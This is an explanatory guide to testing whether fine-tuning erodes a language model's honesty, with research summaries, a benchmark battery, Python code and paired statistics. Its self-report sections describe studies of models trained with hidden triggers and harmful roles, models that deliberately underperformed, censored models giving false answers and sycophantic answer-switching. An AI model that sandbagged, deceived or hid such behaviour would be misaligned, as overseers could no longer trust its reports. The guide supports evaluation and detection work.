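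Goyal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), they found that a model relies more on its memory after training on many examples whose answers it already knew. This conflicts with the advice from research on hallucination, which treats known facts as safer training material. If the examples come with documents, training on known facts may teach the model to ignore the documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* therefore adds passages that contradict what the model remembers, so that it can answer correctly only by using the passage.

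#### Fine-tunes that improve faithfulness

Training on document-based questions tends to help. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), this training raised accuracy on every dataset and made the model less likely to stick with a wrong answer from memory when the document gave the right one. Adding the wrong answer from memory to the document still misled the tuned model, but less than it misled a model that was only prompted.

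Training a model to stay faithful to a supplied text can make it worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on such a text. The model became more faithful, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop. In a separate check on everyday requests, scores fell by 36.8% overall and by 22.0% among answers whose length stayed similar after fine-tuning.

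Summaries have received less attention. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to write hospital discharge summaries from more than 40,000 patient records, and reported fewer hallucinations and closer agreement with the records. This is encouraging for users who have a large, accurate dataset of the kind of documents the model will summarise, but it doesn't show whether a model tuned on a few hundred chats will still summarise a news article accurately.

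The wording of a test's documents can change the result. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave models false statements that contradicted well-known facts. When the falsehood was a single bare sentence, pre-trained Llama 3.2 3B went along with it 68% of the time and Meta's chat version 26%. When it came in a coherent passage with supporting detail, the figures were 98% and 95%. The difference between the two models comes from Meta's training, not a user's, but any model that ignores a one-line "document" may do so only because the line lacks support, and could still follow a full page.

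### Can a fine-tuned model describe what it learned?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models can describe habits that their training data demonstrated but never named. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the experiments on open models with LoRA adapters. The models learned to choose risky bets in one experiment and to write insecure code in another. In the third, they played a game in which they had to get someone to say a secret word. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models then described themselves correctly.

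| Learned behaviour | Model | Rank-1 adapter on one layer | Adapter on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky bets | Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 85 | 82 |
| Eliciting the word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66 | 72 |
| Eliciting the word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56 | 68 |

Many of the questions named the trait directly, such as one where the model had to say in one word whether it writes secure or insecure code. The answers may not involve much self-examination. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and a vector that pushes the model towards "risk" might change both the bets it makes and the word it picks to describe itself. The effect was also specific to each trait. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and applying one in the other's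 setting produced correct self-descriptions only 10 to 22% of the time.

Models do much worse on open questions. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained Qwen3 models to have particular quirks, hidden triggers or harmful roles, then asked them general questions about any unusual behaviour. Fewer than 10% of the replies described the trained behaviour at each model size (0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters). The trained behaviours also differed from those in Bozoukov and colleagues' study, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap.

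Shenoy and colleagues' remedy is a second adapter that gets fine-tuned models to describe their own behaviour. They train it across many fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and a user can then attach it to a new fine-tune of the same base. On behaviours not covered in its training, the adapter raised correct reports to 37.7% in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% in the largest. It also produces false alarms. With the adapter attached, 70-billion-parameter Llama models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33% of replies, but comparable models that didn't underperform also reported it in 16%.

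A hobbyist usually wants to know about unintended side effects, which nobody can list in advance. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. They measured how each had changed from its base on 1,523 safety prompts and trained adapters to report the change. The adapters also worked on fine-tunes and safety categories outside the training set. Their design worked better when it processed the base model's output and the fine-tune's contribution separately. But the reports concern compliance with harmful requests, so a user can't learn from them whether a model has stopped admitting ignorance.

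### Fine-tuning a model to answer honestly

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried to make two Qwen3 models more honest about censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers on these subjects but occasionally give true ones, which suggests that they have learned the facts. The researchers trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on up to 5,000 examples, none about the censored subjects, and tested the models on 90 questions.

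The best dataset for both models trained them to admit when an earlier answer was dishonest. In each example, the assistant has already given an answer, sometimes a deceptive one, and the user asks whether it was fully honest and unbiased. The model is trained only on the truthful reply to that question. After one pass through this data, the eight-billion-parameter model revealed 73% of the relevant facts over ten attempts at each question, up from 26%. Datasets with answers written by Qwen models generally worked better than those with answers written by Anthropic's Claude. No method removed false answers completely.

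Casademunt and colleagues included Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, as a control, but training on it also made answers more truthful, though less so than the best honesty data. They suggest that any fine-tuning might weaken the censorship, or that learning to follow instructions might promote honesty. Neither idea explains why the benefit disappeared when they kept Alpaca's questions but had DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rewrite the answers. The main text reports that honesty fell, while the appendix describes it as close to the original level. The benefit therefore probably came from something in the original answers, and they raise the possibility that those answers reflected non-Chinese values.

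Training on Alpaca won't necessarily make other models honest in general. When Hu, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on it, honesty rose on one part of the MASK test and fell steeply on another. The Qwen3 result concerns one kind of dishonesty, which the models' makers had trained into them, and further training could partly undo it.

The same study shows that a model may judge its own answers better when they are presented as another model's. Both Qwen3 models spotted falsehoods in answers presented this way almost as well as an uncensored model did. But when asked to report errors in its last reply, the smaller model reported them more often after true answers than after false ones. Honesty training slightly improved the smaller model's ability to check answers presented as another model's, but didn't improve the larger model's.

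A model's report of the work it has finished is a self-report, like its stated confidence. Such reports matter most for agents, which act through software tools. None of the experiments described here tests whether a fine-tuned agent claims to have run a program or opened a file when it hasn't. Joshi and colleagues' experiment with a tool-choosing model comes closest, but they scored which tool the model picked, not what it told the user afterwards.

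## How can a hobbyist test a fine-tuned model for lost honesty?

A hobbyist can ask the model the same questions with the LoRA adapter on and off, then compare the answers one by one. The graphics card used for training is enough to run this test. About 600 factual questions will usually reveal a loss of 5 percentage points. Smaller sets can check whether the model declines to answer when it doesn't know, resists pressure and uses a supplied document.

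### Keeping everything else the same

The adapter should be the only difference between the two runs. With PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, a user can load the base model once, attach the adapter and switch it off for the base run, so both runs use the same base weights and compression. At 4 bits per weight, an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 4 gigabytes plus working memory. A user who has merged the adapter into the weights and compressed the result should compress the base model the same way, since compression alone can change answers.

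The two runs also need the same prompts, the same system prompt and the same chat template, which supplies the markers around each message. Training software sometimes saves its own copy of the template with the adapter, so loading one copy for both runs is safest. In both runs, the model should pick its most likely token at every step and have the same limit on answer length. If it can reason before answering, the reasoning setting has to match too.

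Choosing the questions before training lets users keep them out of the training data and removes the temptation to pick ones that make the new model look good. Running the base model on the questions first shows whether they are suitable. If it gets only 10% right, it has little knowledge to lose, so a score of 40 to 80% is better. Keeping only the questions the base model got right would skew the test, because the tuned model could lose correct answers but not gain any, and even a harmless change would look like damage.

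### A small battery

The table gives one way to cover the main kinds of honesty. Three of the tests share one set of questions.

| Test | Questions | Size and licence | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the training topic | NQ-Open | 3,610 validation questions; CC BY-SA 3.0 | Right, wrong and abstained |
| Unanswerable and answerable questions | AbstentionBench | 20 datasets; licences vary | Share of each kind declined |
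| Confidence | The same NQ-Open questions | As above | Probability of "Yes" against correctness |
| Pressure | NQ-Open questions both versions got right | As above | Right answers abandoned |
| Supplied document | SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 development questions; CC BY-SA 4.0 | Answers that match the passage; questions declined when it has no answer |

**Facts.** NQ-Open contains real search queries with short answers. Some of the answers are out of date, so it helps to keep only questions that concern unchanging facts or state the year they refer to, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does for its factual questions. TriviaQA is an alternative for small models. Qwen3-4B answers about 54% of it correctly, which leaves plenty of room to measure a drop, but the terms for reusing TriviaQA's questions are less clear.

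A harder set can show whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 obscure questions to 1,000 by removing duplicates, disputed answers and questions that leading models found easy. The smaller set has an MIT licence. Small models will know few of the answers, so the useful figure is how many questions they get wrong instead of declining to answer.

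**Unanswerable questions.** *AbstentionBench* includes questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details, subjective interpretations and outdated information. The first two kinds come closest to testing whether a model admits ignorance. Inspect Evals has a ready-made version that downloads 369 megabytes of data on its first run. According to AIMS Lab, a Stanford group that collects benchmark results, the published scores are totals and don't cover individual replies, so the user has to run the base model too, even if it already has a published score.

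In several sets of this kind, the unanswerable questions differ from the answerable ones in style. A user can make 100 more closely matched pairs by taking questions from NQ-Open, replacing the name in each with an invented one, and doing a quick search to check that nothing real has that name.

A pressure test measures sycophancy. After each right answer, the user's next message suggests a wrong one ("I'm fairly sure it was Sydney") and asks the model to confirm its answer. The hobbyist should write the suggestions in advance and use the same ones for both the original and fine-tuned models. This test needs no judge model, unlike MASK, which compares a model's answers with its beliefs.

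**Documents.** SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions written to resemble answerable ones about the same paragraph, so a model can't easily tell them apart by style. Testing with about 150 questions of each kind would reveal a large change. To check whether the model follows the text when its memory disagrees, the user can also take 50 passages, change the answer everywhere it appears, and see which version the model gives.

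### Right, wrong and abstained

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has started to bluff more or become more cautious. In this invented example, two tuned models each get 25 fewer answers right than the base model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 300 | 140 | 60 | 68% |
| Tuned model A | 275 | 205 | 20 | 57% |
| Tuned model B | 275 | 125 | 100 | 69% |

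Model A gives 65 more wrong answers than the base model. Model B gives 15 fewer, but it declines some questions the base model answered correctly. Haas and colleagues combine the first and last columns into an F1 score, which is twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of questions asked and questions attempted. The score is 0.64 for the base model, 0.56 for A and 0.61 for B. It ranks the models sensibly here, but the three counts are more informative and just as easy to publish.

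A model can also start to abstain more on every kind of question, as happened with rehearsal, one of the repairs Shi and colleagues tried. Abstaining on more unanswerable questions is progress only if the gap between the abstention rates for unanswerable and answerable questions doesn't shrink.

### Reading confidence from the first token

To measure confidence with the "Yes" method, the user needs only the first token of the model's verdict on its own answer. Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." This Python function does the calculation for a model loaded with PEFT, where `messages` holds the question, the model's answer and that prompt:

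```python
@torch.no_grad()
def p_yes(messages):
    inputs = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        messages, add_generation_prompt=True,
        return_dict=True, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
    scores = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1]
    yes = tokenizer.encode("Yes", add_special_tokens=False)[0]
    no = tokenizer.encode("No", add_special_tokens=False)[0]
    return torch.softmax(scores[[yes, no]].float(), dim=0)[0].item()

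tuned = p_yes(tuned_messages)
with model.disable_adapter():
    base = p_yes(base_messages)
```

The `logits` are the model's raw scores for every possible next token. Applying softmax to the scores for "Yes" and "No" gives P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" scores 21 and "No" scores 19, the confidence is 0.88. Xie and colleagues calculate the same ratio with vLLM, a faster program for running models, by requesting one token of output and the 20 most likely candidates. If "Yes" or "No" isn't among the 20, they treat its probability as zero.

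The ratio means little when the model puts most of its probability on tokens other than "Yes" and "No". A model tuned to talk like a pirate may put 95% on "Arr", and the remaining 5% can still produce a confident-looking ratio of 0.9. Recording P(Yes) + P(No) as well helps catch this, since a small sum is a reason to distrust the result. A reasoning model may need its thinking mode switched off, or the first token will be part of its reasoning.

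Each version normally rates its own answers, so a change in confidence may reflect only a change in the answers. Having both versions rate the *base* model's answers removes that ambiguity. If the tuned version gives the same wrong answers a much higher probability of "Yes", its ratings have become less reliable.

### Is the loss real?

Suppose the base model gets 300 of 500 questions right and the tuned model 275. Between the two runs, 60 answers changed from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. The other 405 questions had the same outcome both times and say nothing about which version is better. If the adapter made no difference on average, the 95 changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

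z = (60 − 35) / √(60 + 35) = 25 / 9.75 = 2.56

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time, so the loss is probably real. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 percentage points.

Someone who had only the two totals would have to treat the runs as independent samples:

z = (0.60 − 0.55) / √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500) = 0.05 / 0.0312 = 1.60

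That is a probability of about 11%, which most people would dismiss as noise. The independent test misses the loss because it allows for the possibility that one run had harder questions, which can't happen when both runs use the same questions.

An exact version of the paired test is better when few answers have changed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, runs it with one line of Python using the SciPy library. For this example the line is `scipy.stats.binomtest(60, 95, 0.5)`, which gives a probability of about 1.4%.

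Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 23% chance of showing at least one loss that isn't there. A user can name one test in advance as the main one, such as the factual questions, and treat the others as clues. Alternatively, the user can divide the threshold by five, to 1%, which the loss in the example would narrowly miss.

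#### How many questions?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions a paired test needs. In terms of the share of questions whose outcome changes, it is

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true loss in accuracy and d is the share of questions that only one of the two versions gets right. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the loss. In the example, d is 95/500, or 19%. The last column assumes a base model that gets 60% of questions right.

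| True loss | Paired test, 19% of outcomes change | Paired test, 10% change | Runs treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,720 | 1,950 | 9,490 |
| 5 points | 590 | 310 | 1,530 |
| 10 points | 140 | 70 | 385 |

Five hundred questions are slightly too few to detect a 5-point loss reliably, since they would reveal it only about 73% of the time. Detecting a 2-point loss would take more questions than NQ-Open contains, unless the fine-tune changed few answers.

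It helps to check that a general-purpose sample-size calculator handles paired data. Kotawala shows that with three popular calculators, including G\*Power, adjusting an unpaired result by hand in the obvious way gives about half the correct number of questions. In one case, the result was 515 when the correct number was 1,028.

The same formula can also give the smallest difference that a fixed set of questions can detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating this to decide whether the test is worth running. With 100 questions and 19% of outcomes changing, the smallest loss a user could reliably detect is about 12 points, so finding "no significant difference" on such a test is poor evidence that the model is unharmed.

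All of this assumes that the questions are fairly independent. The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a model that loses the ability to answer one of them may lose the ability to answer them all. The test would then count one change as 119 separate pieces of evidence. Removing near-duplicate questions before training avoids the problem.

### What is wrong with TruthfulQA?

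TruthfulQA is the obvious choice, and much of the research on fine-tuning relies on it, but its multiple-choice versions are easier to game than they look. The benchmark has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions and, according to AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC* page, an Apache 2.0 licence.

In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format, several wrong options often say nearly the same thing, so a model can do well by choosing the odd one out. TruthfulQA's creators acknowledged this in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* and introduced a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of the answers in this version still hints at which one is true. A simple classifier trained on six surface features of each answer, such as its length and how many negations and hedges it contained, picked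 out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. One reason, according to the paper's website, is that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

Fine-tuning can distort a before-and-after test by changing which styles of answer a model tends to pick. A model trained on cheerful, agreeable replies may become less likely to pick an option starting with "No", and its score would fall even if its beliefs hadn't changed. The problem is worse in HaluEval's question-answering set, where hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, and the same six features separate them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.973). Training a model on short answers could shift its HaluEval score in either direction. This weakens the HaluEval results that Prashant and colleagues report and, to a lesser extent, all TruthfulQA results.

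Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the leak and released the remaining 476 as TruthfulQA-476 under an Apache 2.0 licence. On this smaller set, the classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%, and 14 open-weight models rank in nearly the same order as on the full set. Other cues may remain, since the cleaning targeted only those six features. The smaller set is also less sensitive: if 19% of outcomes change, the smallest loss it can reliably detect is about 5.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the full 790 pairs.

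TruthfulQA's questions have been public since 2021, so most base models have probably seen them along with the answers. Both runs benefit from this contamination, but a drop in the score might only mean that fine-tuning disrupted some memorised answers. If the user's dataset includes TruthfulQA questions, the score may rise without the model becoming more honest. A text search of the training file will find any such questions.

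TruthfulQA is still a reasonable extra test, preferably with free-text answers, because it checks whether a model repeats popular myths, which trivia doesn't. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that judge models' verdicts agree with people's more closely than multiple-choice scores do. It also found that informativeness matters, since a model can avoid false statements by saying very little.

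### Other false alarms

#### A new format mistaken for lost knowledge

Exact-match scoring, a common default for short factual questions, marks "Canberra" correct and "That would be Canberra, mate!" wrong. A fine-tune for tone can therefore appear to erase a model's knowledge. Fine-tuning can also raise the score without adding knowledge. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions with short answers, the length of the models' replies became more uniform, which could make exact matches more likely.

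A hobbyist can mark any reply that contains a listed answer as correct, then read the replies whose mark changed after fine-tuning. The worked example has only 95 of these, which take under an hour to read, and they determine the result. Whoever reads them shouldn't know which version wrote which reply. The matching also passes wrong replies such as "It isn't Canberra", so the newly right answers need reading as well as the newly wrong ones.

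A hobbyist can also put three worked examples with short answers in both prompts. If the gap closes, the format probably caused it. A model that writes very long responses may also hit the length limit before it reaches the answer.

#### Judge errors

A language model can grade the answers, and a good one is accurate on simple questions. Hu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, which agreed with a panel of five people on 99 of 100 trivia answers. Grading errors matter most when they affect one version of the model more than the other. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 1% of the base model's correct answers but 6% of the tuned model's, because the tuned model writes in an unusual style. If each model gave 300 correct answers, the tuned model would appear to have given 15 fewer than the base model.

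Haas and colleagues looked for replies that confuse a judge by having it grade each one ten times, with a lot of randomness, and reading those with the most disagreement. Four patterns kept recurring:

- a correct answer with extra information, or one that corrects an assumption in the question
- a number that is only approximately right
- a claim that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find
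- a hedge or partial refusal.

The last two are hard to mark as either wrong or abstained, and fine-tuning may well change how often a model uses them. Before marking any replies, the user should decide how to count one like "I'm not certain, but possibly 1896". The simplest rule is to count it as an attempt, since it gives an answer that can be right or wrong.

#### Calibration error on small samples

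In practice, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero. If its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 answers in ten equal bins, and about 0.04 on 500. A rise from 0.08 to 0.12 on 100 questions could therefore be chance.

The Brier score suits small samples better because it allows a paired comparison. For each question, the user subtracts the base model's squared error from the tuned model's, then averages the differences. If the differences on 600 questions have an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√600, or about 0.012. The average increase in error is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy then shows whether the model has become overconfident or just less accurate.

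### What the software can do

EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* is the standard free tool for benchmarks, and it can load a LoRA adapter on top of a compressed base model. This command runs the factual test on the tuned version:

```
lm_eval --model hf \
  --model_args pretrained=BASE,load_in_4bit=True,peft=ADAPTER \
  --tasks nq_open --limit 600 --apply_chat_template \
  --log_samples --output_path tuned
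```

To run the base model, the user leaves out `peft=ADAPTER` and changes the output path. The `--log_samples` option saves every reply, which the paired test needs because the summary gives only totals. The user then sorts the saved replies into right, wrong and abstained. The confidence and pressure tests depend on the model's earlier answers, so they are easier to run with a short script.

The harness can also test GGUF files, a compressed format many people use to run models at home, so a user can check the exact file they plan to publish. Loading these files can take hours unless the user provides the path to a separate tokenizer. The harness also works with vLLM, but vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of Hugging Face's software, so both runs should use the same software.

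They should also use the same version of the harness. The notes for version 0.4.12 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*) list many corrections to individual tests, so a base score from last year's version isn't a safe comparison for a new fine-tune. One correction fixes the location of the data for the free-text version of TruthfulQA. Another blocks thinking mode with multiple-choice tests, a combination that used to fail without warning. A preview of version 0.5 makes it much easier to switch a test between multiple-choice and free-text formats.

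Inspect Evals is more convenient for testing abstention. People whose app doesn't show token probabilities could use Abstain-QA, the dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions from *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, because it doesn't require those probabilities.

### Deciding what to do

The right response depends on which tests got worse. The table is a rule of thumb for users who have ruled out a change of format.

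| Result | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| No significant loss, and the interval excludes any loss the user would care about | Publish the model with the results |
| No significant loss, but a wide interval | Run more questions |
| Facts lost outside the topic, and the new task has performance to spare | Lower the adapter's strength |
| Many more wrong answers, a smaller abstention gap, or more right answers abandoned under pressure | Retrain |
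| Facts lost, but the model still follows documents and its confidence still separates right from wrong | Add retrieval |
| Confidence too high, but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones | Rescale the confidence |
| A small loss, or one outside the model's intended use | Publish a warning |

**Lowering the adapter's strength** takes no training, so it is worth trying first, for example at 75% and 50%, but it may not help. The averaging experiment by Prashant and colleagues made truthfulness worse and also lowered instruction-following scores, by 37.8 points in Qwen3-4B and 50 in Llama 3 8B. A weaker adapter is worth keeping only if it does better on the tests. Picking the best of several strengths also inflates its score on the questions used to choose it, so the final check needs new ones. NQ-Open is large enough to supply another 600.

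Retraining is the better choice when the model's behaviour has changed as well as its knowledge. The most promising changes to the training run are a lower learning rate and fewer passes over the data. If the model makes up answers, the training file may have too many facts that were new to it, or no examples of declining to answer. If it drops correct answers when the user pushes back, the file may have too many replies that agree with the user.

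**Retrieval** means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. It can make up for lost facts only if the model uses the documents, so the document test should come first. If the model's confidence scores are good, the system can look things up only when confidence is low. In Xie and colleagues' experiment on trivia questions, retrieving documents for every question raised a well-calibrated model's accuracy by 19.75 points. Retrieving them only for the 58% of questions with confidence below 0.7 raised it by 18.75 points.

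**A warning** belongs on the model card, the description page that accompanies a model on Hugging Face. It is enough when the loss is small or doesn't matter for the intended use, as with a storytelling model that has become worse at trivia. It isn't enough for a medical assistant that has started inventing answers. A useful entry gives the exact base model, the compression, the adapter strength, the questions and software version, and the counts for both versions. For the worked example, it might read:

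> On 500 NQ-Open questions, this model answered 275 correctly and its base model answered 300. This model missed 60 questions that the base model got right, and got 35 right that the base model missed. The 95% interval for the net drop in accuracy is 1.2 to 8.8 percentage points. I recommend checking this model's factual claims before relying on them.

The harness can upload the results and the individual replies to Hugging Face. A user who has written new test questions may prefer to upload the replies privately, because public questions can end up in the training data of later models.
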